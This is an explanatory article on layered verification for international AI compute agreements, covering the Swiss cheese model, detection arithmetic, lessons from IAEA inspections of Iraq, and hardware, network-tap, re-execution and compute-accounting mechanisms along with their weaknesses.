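# Layered verification: combining checks that do not fail together (the Swiss cheese model)

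## What verification is and why checks are layered

Verification is how one party to an agreement finds out whether another party is keeping it. Most experience with it comes from arms control. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) give the example of New START, a nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia that allowed 18 on-site inspections a year, during which inspectors did things like count the re-entry vehicles on deployed missiles. They say that a verification system must give warning early, before the violator has gained a meaningful advantage, and reliably, so that a violation would very probably be detected. Enforcement, meaning how the other side responds to a violation, is a separate question.

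Layered verification applies several checks to the same obligation because no single check is reliable enough by itself. Designers hope that if one check misses a violation, another will catch it. People usually draw this as a stack of Swiss cheese slices, a picture that comes from the study of accidents and fits verification less well than it first appears to.

### A simple case

Suppose two states agree to tell each other about every AI training run above a certain size. A training run is the long computation that produces an AI model, and engineers measure its size in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps the chips carry out. Let the threshold be 10^26 FLOP, ten times the figure Wasil and colleagues gave for the most powerful systems of 2024. The agreement bans nothing, so a state breaks it only by failing to report a run or by describing one falsely.

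Each state is the prover (the party that must show it complies) for its own runs and the verifier (the party that judges compliance) for the other state's. The prover's declaration is its report on its own facilities and activities. It might list four runs above the limit this year, with the two data centres where they took place, their dates and the amount of computing they used. A cheating state would file a declaration too, so the declaration proves little by itself, but it commits the prover to details that other evidence can contradict.

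To test it, the verifier splits the agreement into separate checkable statements, or claims. Three will do for now:

- The declared runs were as the prover described them.
- No other large run took place at the declared data centres.
- The prover has no data centres that it left out.

A mechanism is a method or device that helps check at least one claim. Inspectors might read activity logs stored on the chips. Meters might measure the electricity that reaches a data centre, from which analysts can roughly estimate how much computing it did, though Wasil and colleagues warn that coarse measurements may catch only large violations. Satellites with infrared cameras might look for heat from unlisted data centres.

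A layer is a set of similar mechanisms that together check every claim once. In this example, an on-site layer could use log inspections at the declared data centres to check the first two claims and short-notice visits to suspicious buildings to check the third. A remote layer could use electricity readings for the first two claims and infrared images for the third. With both layers in place, every check has a backup.

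The definition is usefully stricter than everyday usage. If a regime inspects logs at declared sites and uses satellites for everything else, each claim gets only one check, even though the two mechanisms sound like two lines of defence. The satellites would not help detect false logs.

### Misses, false alarms and what an alarm is worth

Good figures for the error rates of AI verification mechanisms are hard to find. Wasil and colleagues say that nobody has yet determined how well some hardware-based methods work in the real world. The numbers below are therefore invented, only to show the arithmetic.

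A miss is a violation that a check does not report. If the on-site layer fails to report 20 of every 100 violations, its miss probability is 0.20. A false alarm is a report of a violation that did not happen. If the same layer raises an alarm in 5 of every 100 years in which the prover complied, its false-alarm probability is 0.05. Reducing one tends to increase the other, because an inspector who treats every gap in a log as proof of cheating will miss few violations but accuse many honest people.

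If a remote layer that misses 30 violations in 100 is added, the share that gets past both layers is 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.06, or 6 in 100, only if the layers are conditionally independent. This means that, given that a violation has happened, whether one layer misses it does not change the probability that the other does. If the remote layer instead misses everything the on-site layer misses, the combined figure is 0.20, and the second layer adds no detection. Most of the difficulty in designing a layered regime is in keeping the layers from missing the same violations.

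Conditional independence means that, given whether there was a secret run, the errors of one check carry no information about the errors of the other. Two working checks should not be independent unconditionally, because an alarm from one makes a violation more likely, and so makes an alarm from the other more likely.

Extra layers also add false alarms. If the remote layer has a false-alarm probability of 0.05 as well, and the verifier acts on any alarm from either layer, an honest prover faces an accusation in nearly 10 years out of 100 instead of 5 (again assuming conditional independence, this time given compliance).

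A verifier can judge how much an alarm means by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the alarm is if the prover is violating than if it is complying. The on-site layer raises an alarm in 80 percent of violating cases and 5 percent of complying ones, so its alarm has a likelihood ratio of 0.80 / 0.05 = 16. The verifier multiplies its initial odds of a violation by this ratio. If it initially thought there was a 5 percent chance of a violation, which is odds of 1 to 19, the alarm raises the odds to 16 to 19, or about 46 percent. Even after an alarm from a fairly good check, a violation is still slightly less likely than not, because honest provers were so much more common to begin with.

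A second alarm, from the remote layer, has a likelihood ratio of 0.70 / 0.05 = 14. Multiplying the previous odds by 14 gives 224 to 19, or a probability of about 92 percent. Like the miss calculation, this step assumes conditional independence, but here the assumption must hold under both violation and compliance. If both layers raised alarms because the same informant phoned both teams, the second alarm adds no new evidence, and the verifier's estimate should stay near 46 percent.

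The absence of an alarm is also evidence, though weaker than an alarm. The on-site layer raises no alarm in 20 percent of violating cases and 95 percent of complying ones. That is a likelihood ratio of about 0.21, which lowers the probability of a violation from the original 5 percent to about 1 percent.

### The Swiss cheese model

James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester, set out the Swiss cheese model around 1990 to explain how accidents happen in organisations with many safeguards. Each slice is a defence, such as a procedure, an alarm or a check by a second person. Each hole is a weakness in that defence, and the holes keep changing in size and position. A hazard that gets through one slice usually stops at the next. An accident happens when the holes in all the slices line up for a moment and open what Reason called "a trajectory of accident opportunity".

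Reason distinguished active failures from latent conditions. Active failures are unsafe acts tied directly to the accident, such as a pilot's navigation error. Latent conditions, which he first called latent failures, are background faults that can lie dormant for days or months until something triggers them. In a common example, a hospital pharmacy keeps two drugs in similar packaging side by side for a long time without incident, until someone in a hurry picks up the wrong box. Picking up the wrong box is the active failure, and the similar packaging and shelf placement are the latent conditions. Disciplining the person who made the mistake doesn't fix those conditions.

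The distinction between active failures and latent conditions applies fairly well to verification. An inspector who misreads a log commits an active failure, and the next inspector will probably read it correctly. A logging standard that omits one type of chip is a latent condition. It leaves the same hole in every inspection, however careful the inspectors are. If the electricity analysts rely on the same list of chip types for their estimates, their check has that hole too.

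The main criticism of the model is that it does not define the holes or explain why they line up. This makes it easy to fit to almost any accident afterwards, which partly explains its popularity. The labels have also changed. In the early years, when researchers were trying to merge Reason's model with a rival theory of accidents by Willem Albert Wagenaar, diagrams labelled the slices "active failures", "preconditions" and "latent failures". In the later version, the slices are barriers, and the failures explain why each barrier has a hole. That is an improvement, but it still provides no way to find the holes beforehand or work out how often they line up, so the diagram cannot be used to calculate the probability of a miss.

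The Swiss cheese model had appeared in the literature on AI agreements by 2024. Wasil and colleagues reviewed ten verification methods in three groups: those that a state can use without the other side's help, such as satellites and financial intelligence; those that need the other side to let inspectors in; and those that need special features in the chips. They observed that no single method is foolproof and that a combination could form a "Swiss cheese" model, with the strengths of some methods covering the weaknesses of others. This is a sensible aim for a designer, but whether a combination achieves it depends on the methods, and Wasil and colleagues did not calculate what their ten would miss together.

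### Somebody is looking for the holes

In an accident, the holes in the layers line up by chance. When the model is applied to agreements, the most important difference is that a violator deliberately looks for a place where the holes line up.

A small calculation illustrates how much this matters. Suppose a secret training run could follow any of ten routes, such as using an unlisted warehouse, a dozen small sites, or the idle hours of a declared data centre. The on-site layer misses the run on two of the routes and the remote layer misses it on three, but each is certain to catch it on the others, so their miss rates are 0.20 and 0.30, as before. Suppose also that the routes each layer misses are random and independent of those the other misses.

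A violator who picks a route at random gets past both layers 6 percent of the time, as in the earlier calculation. A violator who knows both sets of blind spots gets through whenever the sets share a route. The chance that they share none is 7/10 × 6/9, or about 0.47, so this violator gets through about 53 percent of the time. The layers are the same and their blind spots are still independent, but the 6 percent was an average over all routes, and an informed violator chooses a route that both layers miss if there is one.

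That is the extreme case. A real violator knows its own buildings well and can read the inspection procedures in the treaty, but it knows much less about what the other side's satellites can resolve or which of its own engineers have been passing on information. This ignorance lowers the figure from 53 towards 6, so a verifier has reason to keep some of its methods secret.

Evading one check can also expose a violator to another, so layering can work better than the simple multiplication suggests. Splitting a run across many small sites makes each one harder to see from orbit, but it presumably also takes more buildings and staff, which leaves more people who might report it. If avoiding the satellites makes a leak more likely, each check covers gaps in the other, as in the Swiss cheese model. A designer can deliberately look for such pairs. Accident prevention has no real counterpart to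 this, since a hazard does not change its path to avoid a barrier.

Wasil and colleagues assumed from the start that a party would be actively trying to hide unauthorised data centres or training runs. Their proposals for later work included an exercise in rounds, in which one team thinks of a way to hide a training run, a second team names the methods that would catch it, and the first team then tries to evade those methods. Unlike adding more slices and relying on the average, this exercise directly targets the blind spots that the checks share.

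### Where matters stand in December 2026

The United States and China have agreed to keep talking about AI and, by the American account, have agreed on one principle for its military use, but they have published nothing that an inspector could check. In September they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026), but by mid-November it was not yet operational, according to VOA (2026), citing Reuters. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the next day that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military operation that uses AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). No written statement from the talks contains that agreement (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human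 control of military SI*). The Chinese foreign ministry's account spoke of keeping AI under human control but did not mention limits on military systems, and neither rules nor a way of checking them had appeared (Centrum.cz, *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*). Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI, without saying what they would contain or when the two sides would negotiate them (WGCU, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). None of these accounts mentions a duty to declare training runs. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published five days after the Shenzhen meeting, concludes that finding arrangements both countries could accept will take further research and testing. The coverage of these talks mentions no AI agreement elsewhere that is in force and has international verification, but this is only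 weak evidence that none exists.

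## Dividing an agreement into claims that can be checked

The agreement to report large training runs was divided into three claims. Restricting what the runs may contain would add a fourth. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out four claims meant to cover rules on any large-scale AI computing, meaning thousands of high-end chips running for several months. It is a working paper from RAND, an American research organisation, released before formal peer review.

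They started from a division that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the body that inspects civil nuclear programmes, applies to what states tell it. The IAEA asks whether a declaration is correct and whether it is complete. Baker and colleagues kept correctness as one claim, split completeness into two, and added a claim about whether the rule allows the declared activity:

- The prover used its declared computing in the way it stated.
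- What it declared obeys the rule.
- The declared data centres did no large-scale work that the prover left out.
- The prover has no hidden data centres, and no scattered collection of chips that could do the work of one.

A declaration can be accurate and still describe something forbidden. A prover might list a model that lacks a required approval and hope that nobody notices, or declare training data that contains prohibited biological sequences. Rerunning part of the training would only confirm that the declaration is true, so the verifier needs a separate test of whether the model or the data is allowed.

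If all four claims are true, there has been no large violation, because the claims cover every large use of AI computing by the prover. If there are no hidden data centres, each such use ran in a declared one. If the declared data centres did no unreported work, the prover reported that use. If the reports are accurate, the work was what the prover described, and if everything the prover described obeys the rule, that use did too.

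In practice the verifier is never certain of any claim, and its doubts accumulate. If it is 95 percent confident of each of the four claims and the doubts are unrelated, it can be only about 81 percent confident that all four hold (0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81).

Some rules require checking fewer claims. To enforce a cap on how much computing power a state owns, the verifier only has to establish that there are no undeclared data centres, because it doesn't matter what the declared ones are doing. To check a promise to run a particular model for a partner, the verifier only needs evidence that the prover ran it as stated.

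### Small violations that add up

The proof covers only large violations, and several small ones can add up to a large one. Suppose the limit on unreported training is 10^26 FLOP and the verifier tests each claim only for violations above that figure. A state could do 0.6 × 10^26 FLOP in the idle hours of a declared data centre and another 0.6 × 10^26 in a hidden warehouse. Neither part exceeds that figure, but the whole run is 20 percent over the limit.

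Baker and colleagues suggest adding a buffer by starting with the overall limit and halving the threshold each time the verifier divides the problem in two. Each of the four claims would then have a threshold of 0.25 × 10^26 FLOP, and a prover that stayed just under all four could not reach the overall limit. But the checks would have to detect smaller violations, and many of them rely on random samples and rough estimates, which may not distinguish a small violation from statistical noise.

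### Chains and backups

A prover can cheat by breaking a single claim, and it can pick the one where the verifier is least likely to notice. Verification is therefore only as strong as the checks on the most weakly checked claim. Several checks on the same claim back each other up, because a prover that breaks that claim has to get past all of them.

Suppose a regime would detect 95 percent of violations of each of two claims and 30 percent of violations of a third. A violator who knows these figures and can choose freely will break the third claim, at a 30 percent risk of detection. The average of the three figures, 73 percent, applies only to a violator who picks a claim at random. Multiplying the three miss rates (0.05 × 0.05 × 0.70) gives a detection rate of 99.8 percent, which is far too high because a hidden data centre does not have to pass an audit of the declared ones.

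A designer should therefore spend money on the weakest claim. Raising detection on the other two claims from 95 to 99 percent leaves the violator's lowest risk of being caught at 30 percent. Adding a second check on the weak claim, one that alone catches 80 percent of violations and errs independently of the existing check, raises both detection on that claim and the violator's lowest risk to 86 percent.

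Baker and colleagues present the weakest-claim rule as an approximation. The rule assumes that the violator cares only about detection, but building a hidden data centre costs far more than using an existing one during its idle hours, and someone short of money or time may accept a greater risk of getting caught. The rule also doesn't cover violations spread over several claims. Spreading a violation might lower the risk of detection, if each part is too small to notice, or raise it, because several checks could each catch a part.

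Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), draw a different distinction, between compound and parallel verification. In compound verification, one component covers a weak point in another. Their example is confidential computing, a chip feature that can run a verifier's tests on secret data and sign the result. Someone who tampers with a chip might forge the signature, so the verifier also monitors the chips from the factory to the data centre. In parallel verification, independent mechanisms do the same job, as the on-site and remote layers were meant to in the reporting example.

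Only the parallel kind provides a backup, and neither kind is a chain of claims. Watching the chips on their way from the factory does not reveal what they computed, so if someone breaks the chips' security anyway, the verifier has no second source of evidence about the training run. A compound arrangement is one stronger check, and a designer who counts it as two will overestimate the redundancy. Harack and colleagues also warn that each component may expose something the prover wants to keep secret, so a combination can reveal more than any component would alone.

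### A table for a reference agreement

A table can show which claims have a check and how many checks each has. In an August 2026 article in War on the Rocks, an online magazine on defence and strategy, Mark Daley described a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China that can be laid out this way. Each state would have to declare in advance any training run that used more than a set amount of computing on covered chips, and the agreement would prohibit undeclared or unmonitored runs above that limit.

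Laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large clusters would have to keep tamper-evident records. A jointly governed secretariat would compare narrow extracts from these records with chip inventories and other monitoring. If the evidence suggested a violation, the secretariat would ask for managed access, a visit on negotiated terms.

In the table below, satellite images and power readings represent the other monitoring. The last column covers a whistleblower programme, which Baker and colleagues consider usable for every claim.

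| Claim | Records of chip use | Chip inventories | Satellite images and power readings | Whistleblower programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declared runs took place as described | Logs that do not match the declaration | Empty | Power use that does not fit the stated amount of computing | Engineers who worked on the run |
| Each run above the limit was declared in advance and monitored | A start time earlier than the declaration | Empty | A rise in power use before the declaration | Staff who know when the run began |
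| Declared data centres had no unreported run above the limit | Hours of chip use that no declared run explains | Empty | Power use that no declared run explains | Data centre operators |
| There are no hidden data centres | Empty | Chips that left the factory and are at no declared site | Heat or construction at unlisted sites | Builders and suppliers |

A cell is empty if, with everything else in order, the mechanism would show the same thing whether the claim in that row was true or false. Chips in a hidden data centre send the secretariat no records, and the records from the declared data centres look the same whether or not the hidden one exists. The evidence therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the cell is empty. An inventory's cells are empty for the other three claims, because it shows where the chips are but not what they computed.

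Records and inventories together check every claim once. Without the inventories, the agreement could have excellent records and still depend on satellites to find a hidden site. Baker and colleagues class satellite images as a supplement that a determined prover can get around. Managed access has no column because the secretariat would ask for it only after another mechanism had raised suspicion.

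The same question also reveals gaps in cells that look full. An inventory compiled from operators' reports will omit the chips they are hiding, so it has to start with the factories' output. For chips sold before tracking began, the cell is empty unless somebody can trace them later. It is also empty for chips that a state rents abroad, even though those chips may be where the inventory lists them. The War on the Rocks article therefore treats the two-state version as a simplification and says that a real regime would need the cooperation of other countries that host chips.

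It also separates detecting a hidden cluster from adding up the compute used in a run distributed over several firms or countries. If five firms each contribute 0.3 × 10^26 FLOP to one run, no firm exceeds a limit of 10^26 FLOP, but the run exceeds it by 50 percent. The secretariat will see this only if it matches records across firms, so the claims have to be about the state as a whole.

When negotiators cannot agree on how to check a claim, they can narrow the agreement to leave it out. In early 1963 the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, because instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered three. The treaty the two governments signed later that year left out underground tests.

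### Iraq before 1991

Iraq's nuclear programme shows how much a state can do when no check covers one of the claims in an agreement. Douglas Hogg, a British Foreign Office minister, told Parliament in November 1991 that the IAEA had regularly inspected Iraq's declared nuclear facilities before the Gulf War (Hansard, 1991). He said the agency's reports had indicated no significant diversion of the material under its supervision, but Iraq had got around the inspections in its attempt to develop a nuclear weapon.

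The inspectors were mostly checking declared material, and most of Iraq's programme was elsewhere. A history on exportcontrols.info, written by a former member of the inspection teams, says that Iraq expected its enrichment programme to produce large amounts of highly enriched uranium by the mid-1990s. An IAEA account of the first inspections after the war says that outsiders had years of press speculation but no hard information, and that national sources held what little else existed.

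Iraq eventually tried the route that the inspectors were watching. In a crash programme with a deadline of April 1991, it planned to recover highly enriched uranium from the fuel of its inspected reactors and turn it into metal, but air raids that January stopped the work. A later IAEA report called this plan a "blatant and readily detectable violation". Iraq's choice of routes roughly fits the weakest-claim rule, since it put more effort into undeclared enrichment and resorted to the conspicuous route when it was in a hurry.

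Inspectors needed unusual powers to find the rest. The UN Security Council's ceasefire resolution of April 1991 gave them what one inspector called "dream conditions for verification" in an interview published by PNNL, an American national laboratory. Even so, Iraq denied any work on weapons until mid-October, during the seventh inspection, according to a history hosted by the Federation of American Scientists. On 21 October it admitted that Al Atheer, which it had described as a materials production centre, was also meant for weapons work. It disclosed much more in 1995, after the departure of Hussein Kamel, the general said to have started the crash programme.

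### From declared sites to paths

The IAEA's governing board concluded after the war that its existing agreements gave it the right and the duty to verify that declarations were complete. But it lacked a practical way to do this. *Antineutrino reactor safeguards* (2013) says that special inspections could in principle have checked for completeness, but argues that the regular system could only confirm that declarations were correct.

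The main remedy was the Model Additional Protocol of 1997, a supplementary agreement that states can choose to accept. It lets inspectors take environmental samples outside declared facilities and enter undeclared sites where they suspect nuclear work. By 2013, 117 states had put it into force.

The Protocol has limits. *Nonproliferation and fusion power plants* (2022) points out that it deliberately excludes tritium, a form of hydrogen that boosts the yield of many nuclear weapons, so a complete declaration can still omit it. According to *Neutrino Detectors as Tools for Nuclear Security* (2019), detecting undeclared reactors has depended largely on national technical means, and such a reactor could still escape notice.

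The IAEA used to plan inspections around the characteristics of each facility, but as Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes, it has increasingly planned them around the state as a whole. One of its tools for this is acquisition path analysis. Analysts start from the materials, plants and skills a state has, and list the technically plausible routes from there to enough material for a weapon. They break each route into steps, estimate how long it would take, and decide which steps inspectors should watch.

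A state with a reactor, for example, could remove spent fuel and extract the plutonium in a secret plant. Or it could leave the reactor alone and enrich uranium in a secret plant. It has to complete every step of the path it chooses, so a check on one step can catch cheating that checks on the other steps miss. But it needs only one path, so strong checks on one path don't make up for weak checks on another.

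Suppose, using invented figures, that inspectors would notice the missing fuel 60 percent of the time and find either kind of secret plant 30 percent of the time. If those checks err independently, inspectors would detect the plutonium path 72 percent of the time. They would detect the enrichment path only 30 percent of the time if the plant is its only visible step, so they should look for more steps to watch on that path, such as purchases of uranium or specialised machinery.

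Similar reasoning for AI reveals steps that a table of claims leaves out. Baker and colleagues consider a prover that builds a data centre underwater to escape satellites. Few companies have experience of such work, so the prover might have to hire one of them, and its employees could disclose the project. A prover that foresaw this might prefer an underground site or a disguised building. Baker and colleagues expect either option would still cost more, and involve more accomplices, than building without having to worry about satellites.

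## What each AI verification mechanism sees and how it fails

Baker and colleagues identify six largely independent sources of evidence for checking the four claims, each of which could support a whole layer of verification. One is the security features inside the AI chip. Two are devices that engineers attach outside the chips: network taps, which copy data passing between chips, and analog sensors, such as power meters. The other three depend on people: whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence.

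They could outline a plausible answer to every problem they found, but they expected that a prover could get around all three technical layers until researchers made substantial progress.

| Layer | What it observes | Readiness in mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Code, models and data inside the chip | Some features on sale, probably not secure enough against a state |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips or servers | No complete method for analysing the data |
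| Analog sensors, plus re-running of declared work | Power use and similar readings, and samples of the work | Ordinary electricity meters available, analysis incomplete |
| Whistleblower programmes | What staff know and choose to report | Usable after short preparation |
| Staff interviews | What staff reveal under questioning | Usable after short preparation |
| National intelligence | Human sources, communications and computer systems | Already in use |

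### Records signed by the chip

A chip with secure boot starts only if an approved party has signed its system software. That party is normally the chip's vendor, though a verifier might be able to take over the role. The system software then controls the chip, so it can also keep records. It signs each record with a private key, a secret number held on the chip, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature.

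Baker and colleagues sketch a procedure that runs roughly as follows:

1. The prover loads a job and states whether it is training or inference, which means running a finished model. It also states where in memory the data and the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) will be.
2. The system software examines the code and the movement of data to see whether the statement fits. In training, for example, the chips repeatedly combine their results for the weights, and the weights are the main thing that leaves the cluster at the end.
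3. The software signs a certificate that links the result to the code and data that produced it.
4. The verifier tests the certified model and data through confidential computing, which keeps them secret during the test. The chip releases only the answer, which can be a single pass or fail.
5. The verifier checks that no certificate is missing. Each chip could keep a count of its certificates in storage that only the approved software can change. The software would sign the count together with a fresh random number from the verifier, so that the prover could not present an old count as a new one.

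This covers three of the four claims. To deal with hidden data centres, the chips would also need a lock that stops them working properly unless they regularly receive a licence. Somebody would first have to make sure that every factory built the lock into its chips, and then find the older chips that lack it. The lock therefore depends partly on the same chip tracking it is supposed to back up.

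This layer is the closest to the computation. With the others, verifiers infer what a chip did from evidence outside it or from what people say about it.

The weakness is the chip's own security. Anyone who obtained the private key could sign false certificates that look exactly like true ones. Such security features have a poor record. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found during 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and related technologies. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after making the chip, and replacing 4 million NVIDIA H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

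Secure hardware would not fully solve step 2, because researchers do not yet have a reliable way for the software to identify weights and data that a prover has disguised.

Researchers disagree about whether existing chip features are good enough. Harack and colleagues think confidential computing, which some leading chips already have, could allow a rapid start, but they want more research into how well it resists very sophisticated attacks. They expect newly designed chip features to take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's AI chips. Baker and colleagues doubt that the current or next generation will be robust. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants governments to halt the most dangerous AI development, is also sceptical. Its researchers Scher and Thiergart (2024) warned in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements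 About AI Development* that existing chips may not withstand attacks by a well-resourced state, and MIRI's *Summary* of their work repeated the warning in 2026. For an agreement between rival states, the sceptics have the better case, because the likely attacker is a government that can handle the chips for as long as it likes.

### Taps on the network

A large AI job runs on many chips that constantly exchange data, and a network tap copies some of this traffic. Because the tap is a separate device, its designers can put security ahead of speed, and it can be added to chips already in use. Both sides would examine the design, and the prover could take apart a random sample of taps to check that they contain nothing for spying or sabotage.

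A tap's coverage depends on where it is placed. A tap on each chip's connections would miss very little, but engineers would have to redesign some of the fastest and most closely guarded parts of the machine, which carry terabytes per second. Taps between servers are easier to build because the traffic there is closer to 100 gigabytes per second and the specifications are more open, but they miss data that passes between chips inside one server. Even at this slower rate, a single tap would collect about 8,600 terabytes a day, so it would have to keep a random sample or process the data as it arrives.

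To interpret the sample, the verifier first re-runs some of the kernels, the small programs that the chips execute, on chips it trusts, to confirm that the instructions do what the manufacturer says. Then it compares the logged kernels and data with the code that the prover declared. It could predict from the declared code what the traffic should contain, or reconstruct the program from the traffic. Baker and colleagues call this comparison an unsolved problem with either method.

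Taps fail when important data travels by a route they do not cover, or when it is encrypted. Inspections and cameras can make an unmonitored route less likely. Encryption is harder to reconcile with the chip-based layer, because confidential computing encrypts the traffic that a tap needs to read. The prover could release the keys inside a secured computer, if the hardware allows it. Alternatively, the prover could turn confidential computing off for normal work and use it only for occasional tests on a few chips.

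Harack and colleagues propose a version in which the tap does not have to reveal any data. Hardware in the network would produce a cryptographic commitment for all the traffic, which is a short string that depends on the data without disclosing it. The prover keeps the data and later presents it in a secure data centre, where a computer checks that it matches the commitment. The check fails if the prover has altered anything. This removes much of the secrecy problem, but the verifier still has to determine whether the data shows a violation.

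Harack and colleagues say engineers might design, build and deploy devices outside the chip after as little as several months of focused work, though they see many open questions about the cost and timing of the network scheme at full scale. Scher and Thiergart considered a more ambitious device, a tamper-resistant processor beside each AI chip that could save snapshots of its memory, and thought engineers could probably design and test one version in under two years. Neither estimate covers the open problem of interpreting the traffic. Many devices would also be needed, because full coverage may take one per chip and NVIDIA was expected to ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024 alone.

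### Re-running a sample of the work

If a prover declares that certain code and data produced a certain model, the verifier can repeat part of the work and check whether the result matches. During training, developers save checkpoints, which are snapshots of the model's weights. The verifier picks random pairs of neighbouring checkpoints. For each pair, it loads the earlier checkpoint onto a computer it trusts, runs the declared code on the declared data, and compares the result with the later checkpoint. For inference, it reruns randomly chosen prompts and checks the answers. The same approach works for much non-AI computing, such as a physics simulation that saves its state at intervals.

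A verifier can save compute by re-running only a sample of the segments in a training record. Suppose a record has 1,000 segments and 50 are false. A verifier who re-runs 20 segments will miss all the false ones about 36 percent of the time (0.95^20), and one who re-runs 60 will miss them all less than 5 percent of the time. If only one segment is false, though, a verifier who re-runs 60 will miss it 94 percent of the time. Some kinds of false record contain an impossible step in only one or two places, so the verifier also needs tests that take less compute and can be applied to every segment.

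A false record can also reproduce if the prover constructed it afterwards to fit. Baker and colleagues therefore separate two requirements. Faithfulness means the declared work produces the declared result. Uniqueness means nobody could, in practice, have produced such a record without doing the work.

The verifier tests whether a training record is faithful by re-running the training, and tests its uniqueness by imposing constraints that a fabricated record would struggle to meet. The starting weights and the order of the training data should come from a random source that the verifier can check, so that the prover can't choose them to suit a result it already has. Each checkpoint should show signs of having memorised the data it saw most recently. Performance should improve with more computing at roughly the usual rate.

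Experiments from 2023 support the random ordering and the memorisation test. But the experiments were limited and the tests are rules of thumb, so somebody may find a kind of forgery that passes all of them. Random ordering also does not suit training in which the model generates its own data as it goes, as in some reinforcement learning.

### When honest work does not repeat exactly

An honest prover can also fail the test, because the same program does not always give the same output. Much of this variation comes from rounding. For example, if a chip that keeps three significant digits adds 0.4 to 100 twice, the result rounds back to 100 each time. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. AI chips often add numbers in an order that varies from run to run, because this is faster.

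Baker and colleagues list six causes of such differences in inference, and a remedy for each:

- The code may deliberately use random numbers, so the prover should record the seeds that generated them.
- Some models handle a prompt differently depending on which other prompts they are processing, so the verifier should repeat the whole batch.
- For rounding errors that depend on the order of addition, the simplest remedy is to use whole numbers, because whole-number sums come out the same in any order.
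- That holds only if the chips also treat numbers that grow too large in a way that does not depend on the order.
- Where division still requires rounding, both sides need the same rounding rule.
- Hardware faults can change an output, so the verifier should repeat any calculation that disagrees sharply.

The faults are rare. Two studies measured memory errors at rates of up to one and up to thirty per billion device-hours. At the higher rate, 100,000 devices running for 90 days (216 million device-hours) would produce six or seven errors. Exact repetition is also possible on a large scale. Google DeepMind trained its first Gemini models on fully deterministic hardware, but it used its own chips. GPUs, which are more common, tend to run faster when the order of operations can vary.

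Repeating a training run exactly may take too many resources. The verifier can instead measure how much honest runs vary and treat only larger discrepancies as suspicious. In some training experiments, this natural variation was small compared with the discrepancies caused by a false record. The verifier can still miss a forgery if it tolerates too much variation, or accuse an honest prover if it tolerates too little.

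The verifier can only re-run work for which the prover has kept the inputs. Storing them adds something like 0.01 percent to the cost of inference with a large model. Privacy is a harder problem than cost, because prompts may include medical records or state secrets. The prover could delete the prompts after a few days, or store only a random sample of them. The verifier could choose that sample from hashes, which are short strings that identify the prompts without revealing them.

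### Adding up the computing

Re-running can confirm that a declared job took place, but an undeclared job could have run on the same chips. Compute accounting tries to rule this out by comparing the computing that a data centre supplied with the amount that its declared jobs needed. In its simplest form, the verifier counts the hours that the chips were running and calculates how many of them the declared work explains:

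chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that it achieves. It ranges from below 1 percent to around 90 percent, depending on the job, the equipment and the skill of the engineers. Training commonly reaches about 50 percent.

Suppose a data centre has 100,000 H100s and its electricity meters show that they all ran for 90 days, or 216 million chip-hours. Baker and colleagues use a peak rate of 1.98 × 10^15 operations per second for one H100, or about 7.13 × 10^18 per hour. At that rate, the data centre could have done 1.54 × 10^27 operations. The prover declares one training run of 6.16 × 10^26 operations, and re-running confirms it.

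- At 40 percent utilisation, the run needed 216 million chip-hours. It explains everything.
- At 50 percent, the run needed only 172.8 million chip-hours. The other 43.2 million could have supplied another 1.54 × 10^26 operations.

Ten percentage points of uncertainty about utilisation can therefore hide a second run about 1.5 times the 10^26 limit. To ensure that any hidden run is no larger than the limit, the verifier would need to know utilisation to within about 6.5 percentage points. For the smaller threshold of 0.25 × 10^26, which guards against violations spread over several claims, the verifier would need to know utilisation to within 1.6 points.

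This target is hard to meet. When Meta trained its Llama 3 models, throughput varied by 1 to 2 percent with the time of day. In the example, an unexplained difference of that size would use up between a quarter and half of the smaller threshold. In a data centre with 10,000 chips, even the full ten-point uncertainty would leave room for only 0.15 × 10^26 operations. The method is therefore least reliable, in absolute terms, at the largest sites.

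The verifier can cautiously assume high utilisation, so that a prover gains nothing by working more efficiently than it admits. But an honest prover that achieves only 40 percent utilisation would then have 43.2 million chip-hours it could not explain. Baker and colleagues suggest helping such provers become more efficient, perhaps with compensation. This would require one rival to give another engineering help, which may be politically difficult.

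Power readings offer another way to estimate the total. The verifier multiplies the power a chip draws at each moment by the number of operations it performs per joule, and adds up the results over time:

operations = ∫ power(t) × operations per joule(t) dt

The second factor causes the trouble because it depends on the type of job, the number format, the clock speed, the cooling and other things, so one set of readings may be consistent with several different totals. In training, chips also often repeat a calculation when that is quicker than fetching the stored result. The power readings include these repeats, but the declared size of the run does not. A rule could limit repetition, though banning it would make training considerably less efficient. Inference normally has no such repeats, which makes this comparison easier.

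The verifier could also run the declared job on similar chips, record how power use changes over time, and compare that pattern with the readings from the data centre. An unexpectedly efficient method might show up as an unfamiliar pattern, so this comparison could reduce the doubt about utilisation. Baker and colleagues leave open whether a prover could produce the expected pattern with less work.

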